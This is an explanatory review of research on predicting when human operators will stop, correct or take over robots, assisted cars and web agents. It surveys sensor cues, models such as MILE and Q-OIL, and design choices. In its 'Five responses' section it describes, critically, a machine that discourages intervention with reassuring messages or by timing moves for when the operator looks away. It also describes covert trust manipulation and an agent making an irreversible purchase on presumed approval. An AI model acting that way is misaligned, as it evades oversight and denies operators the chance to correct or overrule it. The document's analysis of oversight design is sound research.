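# Should AI agents act on predicted operator interventions before they happen?

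## Operator interventions and what an agent can do when it expects one

Many machines now do most of a task on their own while a person watches and sometimes stops them, corrects them or takes over. A driver keeps a foot near the brake while the car holds its speed, and a technician watches a robot arm. A user reads along as a software agent, a program that carries out computer tasks such as booking or buying, clicks through a website. Designers can increasingly build machines that estimate when the person is about to intervene, based on the person's gaze and hand movements, the situation, or past interventions. Because the estimate can be ready before the person acts, someone has to decide what the machine should do with it.

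Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and its operator's hand moves toward the stop button. A camera detects the hand, and the arm's software calculates that a press is likely. The arm could slow down before the operator presses the button, but the operator might only be reaching for the coffee next to it. The jar comes from *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which uses it to introduce a model of when people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık also ask whether anyone would intervene if the jar were plastic.

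### Terms

The operator is the person who supervises the machine or shares control of it. ISO (2025) defines the term more narrowly in its draft robotics vocabulary, as a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot and to change its program and parameters. The broader sense also covers drivers and users of software agents, who haven't been designated for such tasks.

An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, corrects or redirects the machine while it works. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines it more narrowly, as a temporary and unplanned change after which the automated process resumes. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver might pause it while a group of preschoolers walks past, steer by hand to keep off the soil around a tree, or tell the car to change direction earlier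 just this once. He excludes permanent changes of settings, and also emergency stops, because they shut the process down and force a restart. Separating stops from other interventions helps a designer, since people avoid a button that forces a restart. But the operator in the kitchen is reaching for a stop button, so the broad definition has to include stops.

In an override, the operator's command replaces the machine's. ISO notes that the machine's command can also replace a person's, as when collision avoidance cancels a person's steering. That case is better described as the machine overruling the operator. In a takeover, the operator resumes control. One press of a pedal can be both an override and a takeover. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that slows for a bend more than its driver likes. The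 driver presses the accelerator, which replaces the car's command and puts the driver in charge of the speed. If the driver had raised the set speed with a lever instead, the car would have stayed in control, but the act would still count as an intervention.

Takeovers also happen at the machine's request. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites a classification with three types of takeover: those the driver chooses to start, those the driver has to start, and those the system starts and the driver must accept. A car that requests a takeover doesn't need to predict when the request will come, though it may need to predict how the driver will respond. The takeovers it may be unprepared for are those the driver starts.

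Handover is the full transfer of control between user and agent, in either direction. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures the return of control to the agent with the handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. If a user takes over and finishes a booking by hand, that intervention does not count as a handback.

Shared autonomy, or shared control in the older phrase, is an arrangement in which operator and machine both contribute to control of the same task. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula for blending the two:

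command sent = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × machine's command

The weight α ranges from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the machine does. An override amounts to forcing α to 0. At values in between, the operator may push gradually harder against the machine's guidance, with no clear moment of intervention.

Teleoperation is control of a robot or vehicle from a distance. It can combine with the other arrangements. For example, an operator who guides the kitchen arm by joystick from another room while software smooths the path is using teleoperation with shared autonomy.

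### Four predictions

When the operator's hand moves toward the button, the robot arm's software could be estimating any of four things, and a good estimate of one may be of little use for estimating the others.

The most direct prediction is the probability that the operator will intervene within a stated time, or at the machine's next step. The definition includes a time limit because a robot arm that reaches the jar in a second can't use a prediction that the operator will press the button at some point today, even if that is nearly certain.

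An agent can also try to predict the operator's goal. Farhadi and colleagues call this intent inference, meaning working out a person's objectives or actions from limited observations. The hand near the button is strong evidence about whether a stop is coming, but weak evidence about whether the operator wants the jar, the mug behind it, or nothing from that counter. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) test goal inference and correction forecasting separately. The two are still connected. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the moment of a correction as evidence about the goal. For example, if the operator sat still until the arm swung toward the jar, they probably objected to the swing.

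Readiness is how quickly and how well the operator could take control if asked now. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists what a driver who has been watching a film must do first: perceive the warning, process it, understand the traffic situation, decide, and get hands and feet back to the controls. The physical steps can finish before the mental ones, so Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, separate the moment when hands return to the wheel from the moment when the driver consciously starts to steer or brake. Readiness also depends on the kind of control needed. The operator in the kitchen is very ready to stop the arm but perhaps not at all ready to steer it around the jar.

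Approval means that the operator would consent to the action if asked. An agent that goes ahead because it expects a yes is acting on presumed approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık come close to inferring approval from the absence of intervention when they treat an operator's choice not to step in as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough. This is a fair working assumption if the operator is attentive and has a button within reach, but if the operator has left the room, the lack of intervention is not evidence of approval. An intervention doesn't always signal disapproval of the current action either, since the operator may stop the robot's arm because the doorbell rang.

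### An expected intervention is not an expected failure

Predicting an intervention is different from predicting that the machine will fail. The operator may hit the button when the arm would have cleared the jar easily, or may be looking at a phone when the arm is about to knock the jar onto the floor.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe people who stopped a robot from moving a wine glass it could handle, because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. They also warn that people can trust a robot too much and let a critical failure happen. Wang and Fitzgerald call the decision to intervene subjective and note that it does not always match the robot's success or failure. The decision also depends partly on habit. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*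 (2026) gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, because it sometimes freed itself. A less patient operator would produce a different record of interventions with the same robot.

A record of past interventions is therefore partly a record of the operator. Software that learns from it can become very good at predicting when a nervous operator will intervene without learning anything about glass. An inattentive operator is more worrying. If the arm slows only when it expects a press, the jar gets the least protection when the operator has stopped watching, because the predicted probability of a press is lowest then.

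Even a perfect failure detector would not predict every intervention. Schwager and colleagues give three reasons why drivers correct an assisted driving function: the car is in a situation the function wasn't designed for, its map or sensor data are wrong, or the driver prefers a different speed. In the last case, the driver steps in even though the function is working as intended. A machine therefore needs separate estimates of failure and intervention.

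### Five responses

Suppose the estimate is good and the hand really is on its way to the button. The arm can respond in five ways.

- It can accommodate the intervention, by changing course in the direction the intervention would have required, before it happens. The arm slows down, or swings wide of the jar. This preemptive accommodation needs more than a forecast of the press, because the right change depends on why the operator is reaching. Slowing down suits many reasons. Swinging wide suits only one of them, and may bring the arm closer to something else. There is also a cost in knowledge: if the hand then drops, nobody can say for sure whether it would have pressed.
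- It can make the takeover easier. The arm holds its plan but slows enough to give the hand time, lights up the button, or shows where it is about to go. The operator still makes the decision. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes an interface of this kind that works without any forecast of the operator's behavior. A headset displays the robot's planned motion, the operator holds a trigger to take over, and letting go returns control at once.
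- It can ask. "Go around the jar?" settles the reason as well as the wish, provided the operator has time to answer. An arm in motion has to pause or slow while it waits, or the jar will be on the floor before the reply comes. Every question also takes some of the operator's attention, including the needless ones.
- It can carry on and wait. The arm keeps its speed and path, and stops if the button goes down. This is sensible when the forecast is weak, when stopping late does little harm, or when the jar is plastic. With glass at the edge of a counter it stakes the jar on the operator's reflexes.
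- It can make the intervention less likely without removing its cause. The arm keeps the same speed and the same path, but a reassuring "path clear" appears on the screen, or the software holds back the move until the operator looks away. A button that needs two presses would have a similar effect. The hand stays off the button and the jar is no safer than before.

The last response is harder to judge when it involves the operator's trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) starts from the expectation that people monitor and stop a robot less as they come to trust it, which the robot can take into account when it plans. Chen and colleagues have a robot clear plastic bottles off a table first, so that its human partner is less inclined to stop it when it gets to the wine glass. If the robot handles glasses well, the partner was intervening out of unfounded fear, and a fair demonstration removes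 that fear. But the same routine would also reduce a justified fear of a robot that drops glasses. Influencing an operator's trust is manipulation when it is covert, serves the machine's objective and bypasses the operator's judgment.

### Three questions for judging a case

The number of interventions can't distinguish a good response from a bad one, because it falls both when the arm gives the jar more room and when on-screen messages persuade the operator not to intervene. Three other questions are better for telling them apart.

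1. Does the early action serve the operator's reason for stepping in?
2. Can the operator see it?
3. Can the operator still overrule it?

A robot arm moving near a jar may predict that its operator is about to press the stop button. If the operator is worried about the jar, slowing down addresses that worry. If a child has just walked into the kitchen, the operator wants everything to stop, so slowing down but continuing past the jar is not enough. The arm can therefore predict the press and still respond badly because it guessed the wrong reason.

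Visibility matters because a successful early action leaves little trace. If an arm swings wide without any signal, its operator may think it is faulty or conclude that it always keeps well away from glass, when it did so only because of the hand. A light or a short message would be enough to correct that impression.

The button must still halt the arm during its detour, and the operator should be able to say that the original path was fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for AI systems classed as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor its operation, disregard, override or reverse its output, and intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Because the article concerns what overseers are able to do, a low number of interventions would not by itself show that a system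 complies.

The answers can differ within a single case. A robot arm that slows down without any signal may fully achieve the operator's purpose without making its decision visible to the operator. A software agent that buys a train ticket because it expects its user to agree may choose the right train and report the purchase at once, but if the ticket is non-refundable, the user learns of the decision too late to overrule it.

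## Signs that a driver or operator is about to take over

A driver who brakes behind a slowing truck usually sees the truck first, then moves a foot to the brake, then presses the pedal. Software can try to predict the override from any of these steps. The earlier steps leave more time but are weaker evidence, since drivers often look at trucks without braking. Once the pedal moves, hardly any time remains. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that on ordinary roads, the driver's first press of the brake or turn of the wheel came a median of 0.08 seconds before the assistance system switched off.

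### Gaze

People tend to look at a thing before they act on it. In the robot demonstrations that *Gaze Prompts* (2026) analyzes, the demonstrator's gaze settled on the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the robot's gripper closed, and on the place to put it down 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened. In another task, catching a rolling ball, gaze gave earlier warning than arm movement but a much less accurate forecast. The forecast of the ball's position missed by 420 pixels on average when it started from the moment the gaze settled, and by 118 pixels when it started from the arm's first movement. These figures are more useful for inferring a goal than for predicting an override.

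It is harder to tell from gaze when a supervisor is about to take over, because looking at the robot is their job. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that robot operators use to label recordings of their own gaze. Some gaze shifts were deliberate checks, as when one participant "just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing". Participants watched a robot steadily when they could tell what it was trying to do, and their gaze became passive when they couldn't. One got bored with a stuck robot and paid attention again only when it seemed to discover a new object. So an operator may look away from a robot when it needs help.

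In cars, studies of where drivers look give a baseline. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Right after they switched it on, they glanced down and at the center console more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* simulates where drivers look around the moment they switch the system off, using data from 290 non-critical disengagements on highways. The model may therefore not fit emergencies.

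Measuring gaze is also less reliable than one would expect from laboratory results. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) tested a system that turned a page of instructions when the reader looked back at the robot. The system worked less than half the time for four of 17 participants. Glasses and reflected sunlight caused tracking errors, and three people rarely looked back at the robot's face, a problem that a better camera would not fix.

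### Hands, feet and grip

Cameras can track a driver's hands fairly directly. *Driver-Net* (2025) uses three cameras to estimate a driver's readiness to take over, in a simulator built around a real Jaguar. One measures the angle of the driver's head, one locates each hand from over the shoulder, and one films posture from the side. If a hand is off the wheel, the software records where it is and for how long, so it can distinguish a hand on the gear lever from one holding a phone.

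A driver's normal hand movements change with experience. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers who were used to Pilot Assist, a system that steers and controls speed, were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. If a new user's hands never leave the wheel, a detector can't use a hand moving toward it as a sign of takeover. A detector tuned during someone's first week with the car could therefore be badly off a month later.

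Grip is harder to observe than position. Yang, McKerral and colleagues explain in *Takeover Context Matters* (2023) that Tesla's cars detect hands through slight resistance at the steering wheel, while Cadillac's use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Resistance to turning doesn't measure grip force, so a Tesla may not detect a driver who squeezes the wheel in alarm without turning it. One Tesla owner complained that the car didn't detect his hand resting on the wheel.

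Muscle sensors could detect the squeeze. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) combines them with eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The software scores how ready the person is to commit to an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a robot arm then holds, assists or goes ahead. The score measures readiness to let the robot act, so detecting that the person is about to stop it would need separate training data.

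Researchers have mostly used foot activity as one input among several. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier model by Deo and Trivedi that used gaze, hands, posture and foot activity to estimate how ready a driver was to take over. Its estimates differed from the ratings of people who watched the recordings by an average of 0.449 on a five-point scale. A foot hovering over the brake makes a quick takeover possible, but a careful driver might keep it there for miles without taking over.

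### Faces and brain signals

An operator's face might show alarm before their hands move. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how people react to robot errors outside the laboratory, using a coffee-making robot placed in a university hallway for about three weeks. Its 49 customers experienced 43 errors and visibly reacted to all but one. They reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after the error first became recognizable, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so some people reacted almost at once and others very late.

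Smiling was the most common reaction to errors, but it was nearly useless for detecting them because people smiled at 60% of errors and in 62% of interactions where nothing was going wrong. People froze in response to 14% of errors and grimaced at 21%, and they did neither when nothing was going wrong. A detector that relied on freezing or grimacing would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss most errors.

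People intervene faster when they have a stop command ready. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. If the first step was wrong, they spoke up about five seconds after the robot began, and the quickest took 2.4 seconds. That delay leaves some time for software to detect a facial cue before the person speaks, if it can read one.

So far, software mostly can't tell from a person's face whether they expect a task to go well or badly. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that included a test of this. Twenty-nine people watched clips of robots or humans at work, cut off before the outcome, and said whether things would end well or badly. The software had to predict their answers from about two seconds of video of their faces. This is close to what an override predictor needs to do,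 because the target is what the person expects rather than what actually happens. The organizers' baseline model scored an AUC of 0.564 on six people it had never seen. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. All three teams with valid entries beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition.

Brain signals are faster, but they come after the person perceives an error. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) shows the usual EEG pattern, a dip at around 200 milliseconds and a peak near 300. In error trials, these times were measured from a button press, so the result can't show how much warning the signal would give before a press. The hand movement may also have contributed to the pattern.

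*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses such signals to train a robot instead. Its classifier learned from EEG recordings of 12 people watching a robot make mistakes. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second windows around known events, whereas a live system would have to find the right windows by itself. They then used the classifier to simulate human feedback while a robot learned a task. For now, the signal looks more useful for teaching a robot afterward than for predicting an operator's intervention.

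### The scene and the route

Some of the best clues come from the robot's behavior and surroundings rather than from the person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress, and participants often stepped in near walls, narrow passages and dead ends. The robot's own sensors can detect most of these conditions.

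In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a predictor on a driving model's past errors. They split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts and used the first to train a neural network to drive. They then ran it on the second part, because a model makes unrealistically few errors on the data it was trained on, and marked a failure wherever its steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set threshold. Another network learned to predict from the camera images and recent driving whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. They tested both networks on the third part.

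"Failure" in that work means disagreement with a human, so the predictor is more relevant to overrides than a crash predictor would be. But the humans in the recordings were driving, and someone who is only supervising may accept a speed they wouldn't have chosen.

Drivers often take over for routine maneuvers, such as leaving the highway, rather than because of a failure or disagreement. Yang and colleagues studied 739 takeovers by 16 drivers using Autopilot or Cadillac's Super Cruise. In about half the cases where drivers braked strongly after taking over from Autopilot, they reached an exit or smaller road within a minute. When an exit followed a braking takeover from Super Cruise, it came 14.5 seconds after the takeover on average. These drivers were probably leaving the highway. In Wang and Zhou's much larger collection, turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs account for about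 60% of takeovers. A car with access to the planned route could anticipate many of these well before the driver moves a hand or foot.

### Looming and the next quarter-second

Wang and Zhou then exclude takeovers for planned maneuvers and study the rest. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which either controlled the car or only logged what the factory system did. After manual review, 6,206 takeovers remained, all during ordinary lane keeping or car following.

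To find out what precedes a takeover, the researchers compared episodes in which the car was closing on the one ahead. An episode began once the closing speed had stayed at or above 0.5 meters per second for four quarter-seconds in a row. It ended when the driver took over, the car stopped gaining, or three seconds had passed. The comparison episodes came from the same drives, at similar speeds where possible, with no disengagement within a minute. The main analysis included only episodes in which the driver hadn't touched the controls for three seconds beforehand. That left 1,887 episodes, of which 308 ended in disengagement.

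The key measure is looming, or how fast the car ahead grows in the driver's view:

looming = closing speed ÷ gap

When a car is closing at 5 meters per second on another 50 meters ahead, the looming is 0.10 per second. The car ahead appears to grow by about 10% per second, and the two will collide in ten seconds if neither changes speed.

Drivers don't expect looming to be zero, so Wang and Zhou also estimated how much of it a human driver would have allowed. They fitted a braking rule to 822 cases in which people followed the same car for at least five seconds after taking over:

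braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

The rule uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. Under this rule, people brake twice as hard when looming doubles, and harder at higher speeds. For each moment before a takeover, the researchers went back one second and let the rule drive from the car's real position behind the real car ahead. Excess looming is the amount by which the car's actual looming exceeded the rule's result. For example, if the assisted car is closing at 5 meters per second with 50 meters to go, and a human would by then have slowed to a closing speed of 4.5 meters per second at about the same distance, the excess is 0.01 per second.

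A logistic model then estimates the odds that the assistance will disengage in the next quarter-second. It uses the time since closing began, closing speed, looming, the change in looming, excess looming, the car's own speed and controls for data quality. It doesn't use the driver's inputs. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds by about 20% (95% confidence interval: 11% to 31%).

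This effect is small in absolute terms. Disengagement occurred in about 1.8% of the quarter-seconds in the sample, so 20% higher odds would raise the rate to about 2.2%. Both rates would be much lower on an ordinary drive, because the study deliberately collected takeovers. An increase of 0.01 is also large for this data, where the median excess was 0.0036.

The model's AUC on drivers it hadn't seen was 0.756 without excess looming and 0.765 with it, so most of the predictive power came from simpler measures of how fast the gap was closing. A more flexible model given the car's recent motion did about as well. Excess looming is mainly useful because it is easy to interpret. It means the car is braking later or less than a person would.

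Wang and Zhou also tested the model as an alarm. A false alarm in this table is a comparison episode in which the alarm went off but the driver didn't take over.

| False alarms | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 second early | Median warning when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% | 1.00 s |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 1.25 s |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% | 1.25 s |

Even the most sensitive setting missed four in ten takeovers. The false-alarm rates aren't per hour of driving, and a car in heavy traffic may go through many closing episodes in an hour.

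A second of warning could still be valuable, because the danger often grows after the driver takes over. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The more serious weakness is that looming depends on the car's own record of the vehicle ahead. That record was missing, late or inconsistent with the video in 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases that the researchers reviewed by hand. A predictor using the same record could fail in those cases.

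### DeepTake's higher accuracies

DeepTake, an older system that Pakdamanian and colleagues first released in 2020, looks far better in laboratory results. It predicted takeover intention with 96% accuracy, takeover time with 93% and takeover quality with 83%. Earlier systems that predicted only time or quality were 61% to 79% accurate.

Twenty people aged 18 to 30 used a desktop driving simulator, and 17 produced usable data. They chatted, used their phones, read or solved arithmetic problems while the car drove itself. Eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze and pupils, and a wearable sensor recorded their pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The system also used the car's speed, pedals, steering and position, the type of side task, and questionnaires about workload and stress. A neural network received data from the ten seconds before each takeover request.

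"Intention" meant only whether the driver would press two buttons on the steering wheel after the car asked them to take over. Takeover time had three categories: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. With five categories, accuracy fell to 77%. Takeover quality was measured by how far the car moved sideways around an obstacle.

DeepTake mainly predicts how drivers respond to a request to take over. Each participant faced 45 events, and in nine the car failed silently and the driver had to notice the hazard unaided. Those nine are closer to spontaneous overrides, but DeepTake doesn't report its accuracy on them separately. The experimenters also chose when the events occurred, whereas a system that predicts overrides has to make predictions throughout the drive, including the vast majority of moments in which nothing happens.

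The 17 participants contributed 765 events, a small dataset for training a neural network, and Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that real-world data could change the results. *Driver-Net* later used a more realistic simulator, and Wang and Zhou used real roads. The real-road results for takeovers without a request are much more modest. They don't refute DeepTake, since the two systems predict different things, but the 96% shouldn't be cited as evidence that cars can predict an override.

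### Why drivers step in early

Drivers often take over because of what they expect the car to do. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version that also handled city streets. One described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic. The car might have accelerated in time, but the driver was "just not willing to find out" and pressed the accelerator. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

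Discomfort can lead drivers to take over even when they expect no crash. Several people said they took over because the car didn't drive the way they would, and one complained that it didn't always act as early as they would. Excess looming may partly measure this lateness, although it compares the car with an average driver rather than the one behind the wheel. Drivers also took over because passengers got nervous, and one switched the system off near a woman and her dog because a clumsy turn would have been embarrassing.

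Distrust also varied with circumstances. Some drivers wouldn't use the system in an unfamiliar city or after a bad software update, and some turned it off when tired because supervising it was more work than driving. A car could record several of these circumstances, such as the software version or whether the driver has used the system on that road before. The participants came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common each is.

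### The same movement can mean different things

A driver who moves a hand toward the wheel may be starting to take over. The driver may also be stretching, or may be happy to let the car keep driving but want a hand nearby because the truck ahead is close.

More sensors help to tell when a driver is only stretching. If the road is empty and the driver is yawning, an override is unlikely. Sensors help much less when the driver is moving as a precaution, because a cautious driver looks at a truck with the same tense face as one who is about to brake. The driver may not have decided yet whether to brake, in which case there is no settled intention to detect.

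A driver can also override the system without any visible sign beforehand. Of the 308 disengagements in Wang and Zhou's main analysis, 12 had no recorded pedal or steering input. In some of these, the system may have disengaged on its own, but a driver can also cancel the assistance with a button under the thumb.

A driver may move a hand near the wheel only as a precaution. If the car brakes every time this happens, drivers who dislike the braking may learn to keep their hands in their laps, and they'll be slower to take over when they need to.

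## Models that estimate when people step in

Several research groups have tried to predict interventions from what the machine is doing, how well it is performing, and what operators did in earlier sessions, rather than by watching the operator's body.

### Comparing the operator's plan with the robot's

Korkmaz and Bıyık built MILE on a simple account of the decision. An operator intervenes when the action they would take looks better than what they expect the robot to do, by more than the effort of stepping in. The operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the comparison depends on what they expect. A probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices, turns it into a probability:

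P(ν = 1 | s, a) = Φ( (Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c) ÷ σ )

- s is the current situation.
- ν is 1 if the operator intervenes and 0 if not.
- a is the action the operator would take.
- Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning how well the task should go from there.
- a′ is an action the robot might take, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of such actions, weighted by how likely the operator thinks each one is. These expectations are the operator's mental model of the robot, written π̂.
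- c is the effort of intervening, in the same units as Q.
- σ sets how noisy the decision is. Korkmaz and Bıyık leave it out of their main formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and adjust it for each task in their experiments.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84%, 2 into 98% and −1 into 16%.

If the operator could choose any of several actions, the overall probability is the average of the formula over those actions, weighted by how likely the operator is to choose each one. MILE assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so they usually pick a good action but sometimes a worse one.

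For the jar at the edge of the counter, we can assign a value of 0 to a jar left standing, −10 to a broken glass jar and −1 to a plastic jar on the floor. The operator would steer wide, which also has a value of 0. They think the arm has a 30% chance of hitting the jar. Both c and σ are set to 1.

| Case | Expected value of the robot's action | Calculation | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
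| Glass jar | −3 | Φ(3 − 1) | 98% |
| Plastic jar | −0.3 | Φ(0.3 − 1) | 24% |
| Glass jar, operator expects only a 5% chance of a hit | −0.5 | Φ(0.5 − 1) | 31% |
| Glass jar, button across the room (c = 3) | −3 | Φ(3 − 3) | 50% |

The calculation uses the operator's estimate of the chance that the arm will hit the jar, not the real chance. It gives the probability of an intervention in a single step. If that probability stayed at 24% for the plastic jar over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one intervention would be 94%. A designer therefore has to fit c and σ to the robot's step length as well as to the operator.

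The robot knows neither Q nor the operator's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid the need for Q with some algebra. If people choose in proportion to exp(Q), the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

Here π is the operator's policy, the rule they use to choose actions. One neural network learns π and also becomes the robot's new policy, while another learns the mental model π̂. Training compares the predicted probability of intervention with what the operator did at every step, including steps where they did not intervene. Where the operator did intervene, the policy network also learns to copy their action.

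In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat the best competing method when all methods had the same small number of interventions to learn from. But the simulated operators intervened according to MILE's own formula. The simulations therefore show that MILE can learn from people who behave as the formula assumes, but they don't show that real people behave that way.

A test on a real robot arm provides better evidence. The arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole in a wooden box, which it couldn't do at the start. With a person intervening, it reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each. Ten other people then supervised the same task, and MILE predicted their interventions better than both an ordinary neural network and always guessing that they wouldn't intervene. These participants intervened 30% to 40% of the time, far more often than a driver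 or a web user would. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE doesn't account for how people watch a robot over time before deciding whether to intervene, and that it assumes their expectations of the robot are accurate.

### Stalled progress

People may care less about the robot's next action than about whether it has been making progress. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They also trained an expert policy for each task, which let them estimate how good any action was and how close the robot was to finishing.

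People tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost ground. The quality of its current action, compared with the best available one, was about the same whether or not they intervened. The researchers built a very simple model based on recent progress. It compares the robot's estimated closeness to success now with the same estimate a few steps ago, and gives a higher probability of intervention if the improvement falls below a threshold.

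| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's actual intervention rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Recent progress is poor | 0.175 | 0.606 |

Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions the model predicted. The progress model did best on both, but it produced nearly five false alarms for every correct prediction.

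This result is evidence against models that use only information from the current moment, although the comparison tested a simpler rule than MILE that didn't include a mental model of the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues also write that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The pattern is less surprising if the researchers told them to do this.

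The participants' corrections were often poor. On average, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish after the action a person chose as after the best action. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, although MILE's premise is that people intervene when they have a better action in mind. Perhaps the participants believed their actions were better. A robot that predicts an intervention correctly could therefore do worse by copying what the operator was about to do.

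### What the moment of a correction reveals

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* treats the moment of a correction as evidence about the goal. It uses recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed colored shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could correct the arm at any time by pushing it by hand. The recordings cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

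The researchers first trained a model to estimate how likely a person was to correct the robot arm at each moment, given a goal and a planned path. The model used seven features of the motion, including whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, whether its velocity was steady, and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. It predicted corrections better than a version that used only path efficiency. Removing distance to the goal from the model improved most of its predictions, so people may respond more to how the arm is moving than to how far it has left to go.

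They then ran the model in reverse. For each possible goal, it gives the probability that a person with that goal would have intervened at the moment they did. With all goals equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

Suppose the arm carries a block past a near hole toward a far one, and a person grabs the arm just as it passes the near hole. If they wanted the block in the far hole, that would be an odd moment to intervene, so the near hole becomes more likely to be their goal. The direction of their first push provides further evidence.

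*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* found that, for corrections made before 90% of the planned path was complete, combining timing with grip position and initial direction located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone. When later corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. In those later corrections, people often grabbed the arm when it was already close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because most people released the arm almost exactly where they wanted the block. Timing is most useful early in a correction, when the robot still has time to help.

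### Forecasting the time until a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to study how an operator's opinion of the robot changes before they step in. They tested two hypotheses:

- Steady decline: the robot's behavior looks a little worse at each moment until the person intervenes.
- Peak and drop: the behavior looks better and better up to some point, then worse until the person intervenes.

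Nobody recorded these opinions as they changed, so the researchers turned each hypothesis into comparisons. Under steady decline, the person prefers the robot's behavior at each moment to its behavior a tenth of a second later. Under peak and drop, the person prefers the later behavior until the peak and the earlier behavior after it, and the software has to estimate when the peak occurred. A neural network then learned to assign each moment a value, so that the values agreed with as many comparisons as possible. A second network used up to ten seconds of these values to estimate the time left until the correction.

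The steady-decline forecasts were off by an average of 0.94 seconds and the peak-and-drop forecasts by 1.11 seconds, with the best setting for how heavily training weighted distant corrections. Forecasts using values learned only from what people did after taking hold of the arm were off by 1.12 to 1.18 seconds. In the final comparison, steady decline also had a lower average error than an adapted version of MILE.

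When the researchers shuffled the values, the errors grew for five of the six models, including the steady-decline model, so those models' forecasts depend on how the values change over time. This doesn't prove that people's opinions decline steadily, because a value trained to fall at every step may partly measure how far along its path the arm is. That alone would help predict a correction if people tend to step in at similar points.

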